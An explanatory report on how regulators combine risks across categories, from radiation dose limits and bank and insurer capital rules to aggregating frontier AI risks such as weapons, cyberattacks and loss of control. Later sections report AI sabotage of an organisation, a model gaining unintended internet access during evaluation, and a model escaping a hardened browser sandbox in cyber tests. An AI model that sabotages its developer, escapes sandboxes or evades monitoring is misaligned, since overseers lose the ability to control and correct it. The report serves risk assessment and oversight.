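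*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) describes the replacement for ALARA as a "graded approach", with stricter measures as workers' potential doses approach the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says this removes ambiguity without lowering safety standards. He expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks clearer rules will help companies design new ones faster.

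The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the NRC has confirmed the science behind the linear model while dropping the principle that follows from it. Katy Huff of the University of Illinois argues in the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026) that weakening the rules without new evidence will not speed up nuclear development.

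The first objection is strong. Suppose a $1,000 shield would cut ten workers' doses from 15 mSv to 5 mSv a year. Under the linear model, it would prevent about 0.004 cases of serious harm a year. If the shield lasted ten years, that would be one case prevented for every $24,000 spent. ALARA would favour buying it, but a limit of 20 mSv would not require it. A regulator that accepts the linear model cannot assume that doses below the limit are harmless, though it can still decide that ALARA costs too much to administer.

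The limits matter more without ALARA, the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. The American limits are looser than ICRP's, allowing workers 50 mSv every year, with no limit on the five-year average, and 150 mSv a year to the lens of the eye. The 1993 conclusion that the NRC's and the EPA's approaches had much the same effect depended on plants keeping doses below those limits where practical.

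### What made a total possible

Radiation regulators can add doses to different organs because those doses lead to the same kind of harm. Lung cancer and colon cancer differ in how often they kill and how many years of life they take, but people can compare them on both measures. An AI developer could also combine a total limit with separate limits, but its harm categories do not share an outcome.

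Regulators also had unusually good data on people exposed to radiation. The atomic bomb survivors included both sexes and all ages, received a wide range of doses, and lived in a country that recorded their cancers and deaths. Patients treated with radiation provided some of the missing evidence, such as evidence about the risk of bone cancer.

Even this record has gaps. No study has shown inherited harm in the children of exposed people, so ICRP estimated the risk partly from mouse data. It had too little evidence to estimate the risk for each of the 14 "other" tissues separately, so it gave them equal shares of one weight. Heart disease and stroke were also more common among survivors with doses of around 1 Sv, but ICRP left them out of the total because it could not tell whether doses below 100 mSv contributed to them. In 2012 Stewart and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.5 Gy for these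 diseases, the same as for cataracts, and urged doctors to take particular care with procedures that could deliver that much to the heart or the brain's blood vessels.

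## Adding bank risks or allowing for diversification

Bank losses are all measured in money, so regulators can combine different kinds of risk without first deciding how one kind of harm compares with another, but they still need a rule for combining them. Under the international rules for banks, regulators add the risks together, as if the worst losses of every kind always came in the same year. The EU's rules for insurers reduce the sum because the worst losses usually don't all come in the same year.

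### How the Basel rules add

Suppose a bank has lent €1,000, of which €920 came from depositors and other lenders and €80 from its shareholders. It can lose €80 before its depositors and other lenders lose any money. That €80 is the bank's capital, and regulators require a minimum amount that rises with the risks the bank takes.

The minimum covers three main kinds of risk. Credit risk is the chance that borrowers won't repay. Market risk is the chance that share prices, interest rates or exchange rates will move against the bank. Operational risk covers fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and similar breakdowns.

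The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees the international standards for bank capital, and each country then writes them into its own law. A bank calculates a capital requirement for each kind of risk separately and adds the results, so requirements of 60 for credit risk, 20 for market risk and 20 for operational risk total 100. The bank adds them as risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one, and its minimum capital is 8% of the total. A credit requirement of 60 corresponds to risk-weighted assets of 750. The bank multiplies the market and operational requirements by 12.5, which gives 250 each, and 8% of the combined 1,250 is 100.

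### The formula for insurers

Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, takes account of the correlations between risks. A correlation of 1 means that two kinds of loss rise and fall in step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. The formula is:

total = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> ρ<sub>ij</sub> × C<sub>i</sub> × C<sub>j</sub>)

C<sub>i</sub> is the requirement for risk i, and ρ<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between risks i and j, which is 1 when i and j are the same risk. With the earlier requirements of 60, 20 and 20 and a correlation of 0.25 between every pair, the squares add up to 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400. Each pair counts twice, so the pairs add 2 × 0.25 × (1,200 + 1,200 + 400) = 1,400. The combined requirement is the square root of 5,800, or about 76.

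| Correlation between every pair | Total requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66 |
| 0.25 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 93 |
| 1 | 100 |

The discount also depends on how evenly a firm spreads its risks. At a correlation of 0.25, three equal requirements that add up to 100 give a total of 71, while requirements of 90, 5 and 5 give 93. Extra risk adds less to the total in a small category than in a large one. In the first example, with requirements of 60, 20 and 20, raising one of the 20s to 30 adds 5.7 to the total, while raising the 60 to 70 adds 9.3. Under the Basel rules, either change would add 10.

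Solvency II sets the correlation at 0.25 for most pairs of an insurer's main risks. It is 0 for life and non-life insurance, since a storm that damages houses rarely changes how long people live. The insurer then adds the requirement for operational risk with no reduction for diversification. If one of the requirements of 20 were for operational risk, the total would be 88 instead of 76.

### Rare losses and average losses

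A diversification discount would make no sense for average losses. If a bank expects to lose 5 a year on loans and 5 on trading, it expects to lose 10 in total, whatever the correlation between the two. Banks normally cover such losses from income and hold capital for years when losses are higher.

Each requirement therefore aims to cover a loss that the firm would exceed in only one year in 200 under Solvency II, or one year in 1,000 for credit risk under the Basel rules. Bankers call this figure value at risk. Suppose a bank's loan losses and trading losses each average 5 and each exceed 30 in one year in 1,000. If they are independent, both exceed 30 in only one year in a million, so the total loss that the bank exceeds one year in 1,000 will usually be well below 60. If the losses also follow a normal distribution, that total is about 45, which is the average total loss of 10 plus √(25²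 + 25²), or about 35.

The square-root formula generalises that calculation. It is exact when losses are normally distributed and measured from their average, because a one-in-1,000 loss is then always 3.09 standard deviations above the average. It is an approximation when bad years are more extreme than a normal distribution implies.

Value at risk can also miss a risk. Suppose two unrelated loans each have a 0.06% chance of losing 100. Neither loss is likely enough to count at the one-in-1,000 level, so each loan has a value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one loan loses 100 is about 0.12%, so the pair has a value at risk of 100, and adding the two separate values understates it. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst one in 1,000 cases, avoids this problem. It is 60 for each loan and about 100 for the pair, so the sum of 120 is again a cautious estimate.

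### Estimates of the discount

Kuritzkes, Schuermann and Weiner (2003) estimated in *Risk Measurement, Risk Management and Capital Adequacy in Financial Conglomerates* how much lower a financial firm's total risk is than the sum of the risks of its parts. They assumed that losses follow a normal distribution and tried a broad range of correlations and other inputs. The reduction was about 15% for a bank, 20% to 25% for an insurer, and 5% to 15% for a group that combines the two.

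In *A General Approach to Integrated Risk Management with Skewed, Fat-Tailed Risks* (2004, published in a journal in 2006), Rosenberg and Schuermann dropped the assumption that losses are normally distributed. They modelled a typical large bank using the median exposures of 17 real banks. For market and credit risk, they used financial data from 1974 to 2002. For operational risk, they simulated 200,000 years of losses, with an average of 65 losses above $1 million per year. They joined the three risk distributions with a copula, a function that links separate distributions without changing their shapes.

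The loss distributions differed greatly in shape. A one-in-1,000 loss was 3.64 standard deviations from the average for market risk, 4.87 for credit risk and 9.09 for operational risk, where most years are uneventful and a few are disastrous.

Adding the three risks typically overstated the total by 30% to 40%. In tests that varied the correlations, diversification reduced the sum by around 25% to 35%. Assuming that all losses were normally distributed produced a total that was about 41% too low on average. A version of the square-root formula that used each risk's actual one-in-1,000 loss gave a result close to the full calculation, and always higher. This is good evidence for the approach in Solvency II, at least when the correlations are right.

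The correlations are the weak point of the study, because Rosenberg and Schuermann took them from earlier work instead of measuring them. They used midpoints of the earlier figures, 0.5 between market and credit risk and 0.2 between operational risk and each of the others. Raising the market-credit correlation from 0 to 0.9 increased the one-in-1,000 loss only from 0.50% to 0.57% of the bank's business. Raising the operational risk correlations from 0 to 0.8 increased it from 0.51% to 0.72%, an increase of about two-fifths. They conclude that a bank's mix of business matters more than the correlations, and call this good news because the mix is easier to observe. But a bank that underestimated the operational risk correlations could still end up far short of capital.

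### When two risks multiply

*Regulatory capital for market and credit risk interaction* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2008) showed that adding a bank's credit risk and market risk is sure to be cautious only if each position carries one kind of risk. Many people regard addition as always cautious because they treat loans as carrying credit risk and trading positions as carrying market risk, and reason that the two portfolios together cannot be riskier than the sum of the two. But when a single loan carries both risks, one can make the other worse, and the total can exceed the sum.

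Their example is the mortgage in Swiss francs, which was popular in Austria because Swiss interest rates were low. Suppose a household borrows francs worth €100 from a bank that has itself borrowed the francs. The household can repay up to €120. If the franc rises 15%, it owes €115 and can still pay. If the amount it can repay falls 15%, to €102, it can still pay the original €100. A calculation that changes one thing at a time therefore shows no loss. But if both happen, the household owes €115 and has only €102, so the bank loses €13.

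Breuer and colleagues simulated a portfolio of 100 such loans of €10,000 each over one year, basing exchange rates, interest rates and economic growth on past data. The table gives the capital, in euros, needed to cover the average loss in the worst cases for borrowers with a 2% chance of default.

| Cases averaged | Market risk alone | Credit risk alone | Sum | Both together | Both ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
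| Worst 10% | 1,102 | 795 | 1,897 | 2,711 | 1.43 |
| Worst 1% | 1,641 | 1,523 | 3,164 | 11,201 | 3.54 |
| Worst 0.1% | 2,032 | 2,257 | 4,289 | 32,568 | 7.59 |

The shortfall is largest in the rarest cases, which capital is meant to cover. For safer borrowers, the ratios ranged from 1.13 to 8.22. Even for loans in euros, they ranged from 1.25 to 2.75, because rising interest rates increase what borrowers owe.

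The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulated borrowers could at first repay 1.2 times their loan. If they could repay only 1.1 times, the ratio for the worst 1% rises from 3.54 to 19.51, and at 1.3 times it falls to 1.83. The calculation of market risk alone also assumed that nobody could default. Breuer and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead make banks calculate market risk as if borrowers were already in trouble. In the example, a household with only €102 would then cost the bank €13 when the franc rose, so the market requirement would cover the loss. If banks assumed that borrowers were in enough trouble, adding the risks would be cautious again.

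Foreign-currency loans are unusual, but ordinary corporate bonds have the same problem. Raupach (2015), in *Calculating trading book capital*, found that their total risk can be 50% higher than the sum of the separate risks. Suppose a bond pays a premium of 1 percentage point over a safe one and loses 5% of its value for each extra point that investors demand. A downgrade that raises the premium to 2 points lowers the bond's value by 5%, and so does a panic that doubles every premium. Together they raise the premium to 4 points and lower the value by 15%, rather than the 10% that adding the two losses would give.

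The Basel rules of the time treated downgrades as credit risk and changes in premiums as market risk. A reform then under discussion moved downgrades into the market-risk calculation and left only default in the credit-risk calculation. Raupach found that the sum no longer fell short under this division. A regulator that adds the risks of separate categories can therefore reduce the error by putting risks that worsen each other in the same category.

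The Basel Committee had started a research project on such interactions in 2006, with 25 researchers from 12 countries. *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk* (Hartmann, Kwast and Praet, 2009) summarises the results, which showed that risks sometimes offset and sometimes compound each other. Research on British banks found that adding risks could greatly overstate the total over longer periods. When interest rates rise, more borrowers default and the bank's own funding costs go up, but the bank can later charge borrowers more and recover some of the loss. Whether risks offset or compound each other therefore depends on the positions a bank holds, and for an AI model it would depend on the threat scenarios.

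### Correlations in the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis began during the project. As American homeowners stopped repaying their mortgages, securities backed by those mortgages lost value, so credit losses became market losses. Buyers then disappeared, and banks that needed cash had to sell at still lower prices. Those losses made the banks less likely to repay one another, which was a new credit risk. The Basel Committee's *Findings on the interaction of market and credit risk* (2009) concluded from the crisis that the two risks can reinforce each other and that a shortage of buyers can deepen the losses.

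A discount based on calm years is therefore too large in a crisis. If the correlations in the worked example rise from 0.25 to 0.75, the requirement rises from 76 to 93. A firm that held exactly 76 would be 17 short of the requirement when few investors wanted to supply more capital. Rosenberg and Schuermann's data ended in 2002, so they did not cover a crisis like the one in 2008.

### Why bank regulators still add

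Regulators have little data from which to estimate the correlations. If 20 years of annual results show a correlation of 0.25, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the true figure lies between about −0.2 and 0.6. If that range applied to every pair in the worked example, the right total could be from 57 to 88. Hartmann and colleagues add that banks measure market risk over days or weeks but credit risk over about a year, often on different scales, and that combining the two properly requires expensive data and computer systems.

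Weak data also make it easy for a bank to choose a convenient number. A bank that assumed a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.25 would need 70 instead of 76, and its supervisor could not use 20 years of results to prove it wrong. Adding the risks leaves the bank no correlation to choose, and anyone can check the sum. Under the European Banking Authority's 2014 guidelines, which Raupach cites, a bank gets no credit for diversification between types of risk when supervisors judge whether it has enough capital.

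Regulators allow more diversification within one type of risk. Under the newest standard method for market risk, banks can offset some positions against others using correlations set by the Basel Committee. They must do the calculation three times, with normal, higher and lower correlations, and use the largest result. This protects against correlations that change in a crisis and prevents banks from choosing which correlations to use.

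Banks object that adding the requirements for each risk makes them hold capital against a year in which everything goes wrong at once, which they consider far less likely than the rules imply. Adding also gives them no reason to diversify, since a bank with a credit requirement of 100 and no other risk needs as much capital as one with requirements of 60, 20 and 20 for three different risks. Shareholders are not the only ones who bear the cost of excess capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* explains that capital is a relatively expensive way for banks to fund themselves, so lower requirements could lead to more lending, but too little capital makes a bank more likely to fail.

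The banks' complaint that adding the requirements gives them no reason to diversify is stronger than their complaint that the total is too high. If regulators thought 100 was too much, they could lower each requirement by about a quarter before adding them, which would bring the total to 76 without estimating a correlation. But the reduced requirement would be too low for a bank with only one kind of risk, and no uniform cut would reward a bank for spreading its risks. The research on compounding also weakens the banks' case, because a sum that is too high for one bank may be too low for another.

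### Basel III in late 2026

In December 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III, its response to the financial crisis. The agreement kept the practice of adding risks together and reduced the role of banks' own models. A standard formula replaces those models for operational risk. A bank that uses its own models for other risks cannot bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard methods would give.

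The United States has not finished putting this into law. Regulators proposed rules in 2023 and, after a backlash, published a new version on 19 March 2026, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). Banks with at least $700 billion in assets now calculate their capital requirement in two ways. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) reports that, under the new version, they would switch to a single calculation with standard methods for each type of risk. The results would still be added into one total.

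The American dispute is mainly about how much capital the rules require. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the 2023 version would have raised requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%, and a revision floated in 2024 would have raised them by 9% for the largest. The March version would cut them by about 5%, according to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). Industry groups still complained in June about overlapping requirements and asked for a start no earlier than 2028, according to *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes* (Wolak, 2026). The proposal had no deadline, and *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) warned that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to prepare. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal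 Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected to finalise the rules shortly. CFi.CN reports that she aims to do so by the end of the year.

The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025 and is phasing in the 72.5% floor. It delayed the new market-risk rules so that its banks would not face them before their American competitors did. In 2025 it delayed them again, to January 2027.

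## Judging an AI model's total risk

The EU's Code requires a developer to decide whether a model's overall risk is acceptable, but it gives no rule for combining the results from each harm category into one judgement. Regulators of chemicals, radiation and insurance each have such a rule. An AI developer could borrow any of them, and which one it picks can determine whether a model passes.

Suppose a developer limits the chance that a model causes a catastrophe of a fixed severity to 1 in 10,000 per year in each of four categories. It also decides in advance not to accept a total above 2 in 10,000. For a new model, it estimates a chance of 0.7 in 10,000 for CBRN weapons, 0.8 for cyberattacks, 0.3 for loss of control and 0.6 for manipulation. Because every category's limit is 1 in 10,000, each of these figures is also a fraction of that limit.

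| Combination rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach fails | Compare each estimate with 1 | No breach | Passes |
| Worst category | Compare the highest estimate with 1 | 0.8 | Passes |
| Diversified sum | Compare √(0.7² + 0.8² + 0.3² + 0.6²) with 2 | 1.26 | Passes |
| Sum of ratios | Compare 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6 with 2 | 2.4 | Fails |
| Separate limits plus a total limit | Compare each estimate with 1 and the sum with 2 | No breach, but a sum of 2.4 | Fails |

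Failing a model for any breach always gives the same verdict here as judging it by its worst category, but the worst-category rule also shows how close the model is to a limit. A limit on the sum alone would pass a model with 1.9 for cyberattacks and zero in every other category. Adding a separate limit for each category would stop that model. Radiation protection similarly uses separate limits for the skin and eyes in addition to the limit on total dose.

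The total limit and the separate limits both matter only if the total limit is between 1 and 4. A model that met all four separate limits would always meet a total limit of 4 or more. A total limit of 1 or less would make the separate limits redundant, because any model that breached one of them would also breach the total. The hazard index for chemicals uses a limit of 1, which this model would far exceed.

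The diversified sum is the formula EU insurers use, with every correlation set to zero. At a correlation of 0.25, the result rises to 1.62, and above about 0.58, it exceeds 2 and the model fails. Nobody has the data to estimate these correlations for AI.

### What can be added

Expected harms can be added together regardless of how correlated they are. Suppose two kinds of catastrophe each have a 1% chance of happening in a year, and each would kill 1,000 people. If they never happen in the same year, there is a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths, or 20 expected deaths. If they always happen together, there is a 1% chance of 2,000 deaths, which is also 20 expected deaths. The total is the same if they are independent.

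This holds only if the developer counts each scenario once and the harms don't make each other worse. If a cyberattack closed hospitals during an epidemic, the two together might kill 3,000 people instead of 2,000. If they always coincided, they would then cause 30 expected deaths. A developer could also count a scenario twice if it fits more than one category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that its own three categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) overlap.

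The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is at most the sum of the chances for each category, because the sum counts a year with two catastrophes twice. Annual limits of 1 in 10,000 on each of four categories therefore allow a total chance of up to 4 in 10,000. This bound holds however the categories are correlated, but it covers only the categories on the developer's list.

The total chance also cannot be lower than the largest separate chance. For the invented model, it lies between 0.8 and 2.4 in 10,000. It would be 0.8 only if every year with one of the other three kinds of catastrophe also had a cyber catastrophe. If all four kinds are independent, the total is 2.3998, almost exactly the sum of the separate chances. Using the largest separate chance as the estimate would then understate the total by about two-thirds.

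The diversified sum, 1.26, would also be wrong here, because it is barely half the true figure for independent risks. A diversification discount applies only to estimates of losses in a bad year, such as an insurer's, because the worst losses of every kind rarely occur together. But the low chance of two catastrophes coinciding doesn't help a developer that is trying to avoid even one.

A bad year costs the insurer more when losses tend to rise together, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls when catastrophes tend to happen together, because more years pass without any.

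Adding ratios is the same as adding probabilities only when the limits are equal. If the developer had set the cyber limit at 10 in 10,000 and estimated the risk at 8 in 10,000, the ratio would still be 0.8 and the sum of ratios 2.4, but the chance of a catastrophe would be up to 9.6 in 10,000. A developer with unequal limits should therefore add the estimates, because the sum of ratios would only show how much of its combined allowances the model had used.

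Capability levels are ranks, like the ratings in a risk matrix, so a developer cannot add them up to get a model's total risk. It can check whether the model has reached any level that rules out release, or report the highest level reached. But the highest level is a fair summary only if a level with the same name means the same danger in every category, and company frameworks seldom show that it does. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it.

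Averaging risks is worse than adding them, even when the numbers are sound. The hypothetical model's average risk is 0.6. If the developer discovers another risk, rated 0.1, the average falls to 0.5, even though the model is more dangerous than the developer thought.

### When one category changes another

A change in one risk category can alter the risk in others. A developer that adds up estimates made in isolation, like those described so far, will miss this effect, as banks did when they treated market and credit risk separately.

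Automated research multiplies the other risks. Suppose a developer's models pose a total risk of 1.6 today, and normal progress raises that by 20% before the next assessment. The total would reach 1.92, just within the limit of 2. If automated research doubles the pace, the total rises by 20% twice in the same period and reaches 2.3. Adding a separate number for automated research would not capture this, because its effect depends on the size of the other risks.

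The size of the multiplier is also uncertain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in capability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses similar reasoning for sabotage, in which a model misuses its access inside an organisation such as an AI company. It prioritises sabotage that could raise the likelihood of another global catastrophe by at least 50%. A 50% increase would make the expected harm from sabotage about half that from those other catastrophes.

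By that reasoning, sabotage can be included in the total. Suppose the hypothetical model has a 10% chance of committing sabotage that raises the other three risks by half. The expected increase is 5% of their combined 2.1, or about 0.1, which should be counted in the estimate for loss of control. If the developer then halves the other three risks, the contribution from sabotage also halves.

A model's skill at cyberattacks can weaken the safeguards in other categories. Suppose the estimate of 0.7 for CBRN weapons assumes that nobody steals the model's weights and that safeguards stop 95% of the risk. Without safeguards, the estimate would be 14. If there is a 2% chance that thieves obtain the weights and run the model unprotected for the year, the estimate becomes 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 14, or 0.97. If attackers use the model's hacking ability to raise the chance of theft to 5%, the estimate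 rises to 1.37. The model then exceeds its CBRN limit, although its biology and chemistry test results have not changed.

A shared safeguard can make several estimates wrong at once. Suppose the estimates for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation are all based on a jailbreak defence stopping 95% of attempts. If it stops only 90%, twice as many get through. The three estimates double to 1.4, 1.6 and 1.2, and the total rises from 2.4 to 4.5.

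Adding still works if each estimate allows for such a failure. With a 10% chance that the defence is this weak, the three estimates become 0.77, 0.88 and 0.66, and the total is 2.31. But the developer cannot assume that an error in one category will offset an error in another, because all three depend on the same defence.

Anthropic failed to notice that a safeguard was not working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's February report did not account for this gap when it rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the later disclosure as a retroactive downgrade. Any estimate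 of total risk that included the February rating would also have left out the gap.

That failure was limited to weapons, but monitoring matters in several categories. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz notes that a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests. A company that could miss this for so long should allow for the possibility that its monitoring also misses other problems.

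### Existing frameworks and reports

Work on combining AI risks mostly comes from outside the frontier companies. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz, Mock and colleagues, 2025, cited by Ziosi and colleagues) covers twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and research institutes. Most have assessors weigh risks together but give no method for doing so. The few with a definite rule use the highest score, the average, or a total that adds some sets of scores and subtracts others.

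None of these rules changes the weights to suit an AI system's purpose. Schmitz and colleagues doubt that one fixed formula could work for every use and suggest agreeing on weights for particular uses. For example, reliability might count for more in a medical system than in a charging station that estimates waiting times. This makes sense for a product with one purpose, but a general-purpose model may be used in a hospital, a bank and a weapons laboratory on the same day. Many of the scores are also numbers attached to verbal ratings, so adding them has the same weakness as adding ranks.

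Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether established methods for combining risks suit frontier AI. They also point out that combining risks loses information. A total of 2.4, for example, could come from four moderate risks or from one very large one, so a developer should publish the separate estimates next to any total.

Anthropic's February report comes closer to an overall assessment than the company frameworks do. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those used only inside the company, and rates four categories after taking safeguards into account:

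| Category | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Its summary concludes that the risk in each category is low, and that Anthropic's development and deployment of AI therefore pass a "societal cost-benefit test". The benefit is that the company remains able to do useful things, including showing that safety practices are workable and informing the world about AI.

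A cost-benefit test needs a total for harm even more than a limit does, because the test compares harm with benefit. Four low risks may not add up to a low total. Anthropic says its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but readers cannot add up ratings given only in words.

Automated research can increase all the other risks, so an error in its rating would matter more than its place in the table suggests. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the February report and expected Anthropic to update the public version afterwards.

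The August report does more to define a total, at least within one category. In Mowshowitz's account, it defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It splits this into harm from known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Each part is the probability of that kind of misalignment, multiplied by the harm expected if it occurs and by the share of that harm that safeguards don't stop. For example, a 1% chance of misalignment that would cause 100 units of harm, of which safeguards stop 80%, contributes 0.2 units.

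The three parts do not overlap, so they can be added. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doesn't know how anyone could calculate the sum or use it. His objection is fair because the report gives arguments rather than numbers for most of the parts. Splitting up the risk is still somewhat useful because a critic can say which part seems too low. Anthropic's arguments pointed to a very low risk, but it settled on "low" because it was less certain than before.

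Cyberattacks are not among the report's core threats, apparently because Anthropic considers them not catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz thinks the report should include them anyway. If a total left them out, the invented model would lose its 0.8 for cyberattacks, its sum would fall from 2.4 to 1.6, and the model would pass.

### What each rule needs

The rules differ in the evidence they require as well as in their verdicts.

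| Combination rule | What it can decide | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach fails | Whether any one risk is too high | A result and a threshold in each category |
| Worst category | Which risk is closest to its limit | Results on a scale that means the same in every category |
| Sum | Total expected harm, or the most the chance of any catastrophe could be | Expected harm in one unit, or probabilities of equally severe harms, with each scenario counted once and interactions included |
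| Diversified sum | The loss in a bad year | The range of possible losses in each category, in one unit, and the correlations between them |
| Separate limits plus a total limit | Whether any one risk or the total is too high | The same as for the sum |

Most developers today can apply only the first rule, under which a model fails if it breaches any threshold. They can use this rule with capability thresholds without estimating a probability. But the rule gives no assurance about total risk unless each threshold corresponds to a known risk.

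If the thresholds do have that link, a developer can calculate an upper bound on total risk even when one estimate is missing. Suppose the invented model passes a capability test for loss of control, but nobody can estimate the probability of harm. If the developer set that test's threshold to match a risk of 1 in 10,000, it can count the category at its full limit of 1. The total is then at most 0.7 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.6, or 3.1. This is above the total limit of 2, so the model fails, and the developer needs either a better estimate or stronger safeguards.

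Rough estimates may not support a verdict. If every figure could be off by up to a factor of three, all in the same direction, the invented model's total of 2.4 could be anywhere from 0.8 to 7.2, so comparing it with a limit of 2 settles very little. A total of 20 would still be a clear failure, since even a third of it is well over the limit. For rare catastrophes, the arithmetic supports adding probabilities over taking the worst one or applying a diversification discount, but it doesn't determine how high the total limit should be.

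### Many models and many developers

The public faces the risks of every model in use, whichever company made it. If five developers each stayed within their own limits but ran a model with a total risk of 2 in 10,000 a year, and the risks were separate, the chance of a catastrophe would be up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Over ten years, it would be up to 1%.

Whether the risks from different models add up depends on the category. Any running model could start a loss of control, so each additional model adds to the risk. Misuse depends on a limited number of attackers, who can choose the model that helps them most. Suppose two models would each create a risk of 2 in 10,000 if it were the only one available. If the same attackers could use either model equally well, having both would still create a risk of about 2 in 10,000, not 4 in 10,000. For misuse, the total risk may therefore be closer to that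 of the most dangerous available model than to the sum across models.

This creates a problem for developers that count only marginal risk, the risk their own model adds to what already exists. If either of the two models disappeared, the attackers would use the other, so both developers could correctly report a marginal risk of zero while the public still faces a risk of 2 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues warn that marginal risk comparisons can let risk gradually increase across the industry.

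Anthropic's February report partly addresses this by giving two assessments. One covers the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers, and the other covers the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. The second assessment would reveal the danger in the example with two models, but the real risk would be higher if a competitor had equally capable models and weaker safeguards.

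The EU Code (Samwald et al.) also has providers assess risk mainly one model at a time. It lets a provider write a single report on several models when readers couldn't understand the risk assessment of one without the others. That helps with a company's own models, but no provider can examine its competitors' models and safeguards as closely as its own. A regulator that receives reports from all the providers is better placed to estimate the industry's total risk, if they all express risk in the same units.

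## Acting when one category crosses its threshold

When a model crosses a threshold in one harm category, its developer has to decide whether the new safeguards should cover only that category or the whole model. Filters can cover a single category, so blocking help with nerve agents does not affect a customer who uses the model for accounting. Security for the weights has to cover the whole model, because anyone who steals them gets its capabilities in biology, hacking and research without the filters.

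### Safeguards for one category and for the whole model

Developers can set output filters, trained refusals and vetted access separately for each category. Protection of the weights, isolation of the training computers and limits on internal use apply to the whole model, so they must be strict enough for the most dangerous category. If weapons and cyberattacks call for security against criminal gangs, and automated research calls for security against leading states, the developer needs security against states. That will usually stop criminal gangs too, so developers can base security on the worst category, even though judging a model that way understates its total risk.

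In May 2025 Anthropic adopted both kinds of safeguard under the name AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic described the filters as "narrowly focused" on CBRN weapons. They check users' requests and the model's outputs, and are intended to block long chains of instructions rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin.

The security half protects the whole model with more than 100 controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A thief who could send out 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to copy 1 terabyte of weights. At 0.1 megabytes a second, it would take almost four months, which gives the security team time to notice.

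### Two precautionary steps in 2025

Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the stricter protections, but the company started work on them because it expected later models might.

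There is a good argument for applying safeguards before anyone has proved that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the safeguards have drawbacks equivalent to 2 units of harm, and would prevent 50 units of expected harm from the release of a model that is over the threshold. They are then worth applying if the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 4%.

OpenAI acted on similar reasoning. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

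Acting early has drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate biology work, and a developer with safeguards already in place has less reason to find out whether it needed them. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but somebody would first have had to determine whether it was.

### Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed Astra's cyber rating 25 days later, on 1 September, and released the model on 3 September.

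An existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks was no longer informative, because Astra scored 100% and might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and these published examples cover few, so OpenAI was probably right to err on the side of caution.

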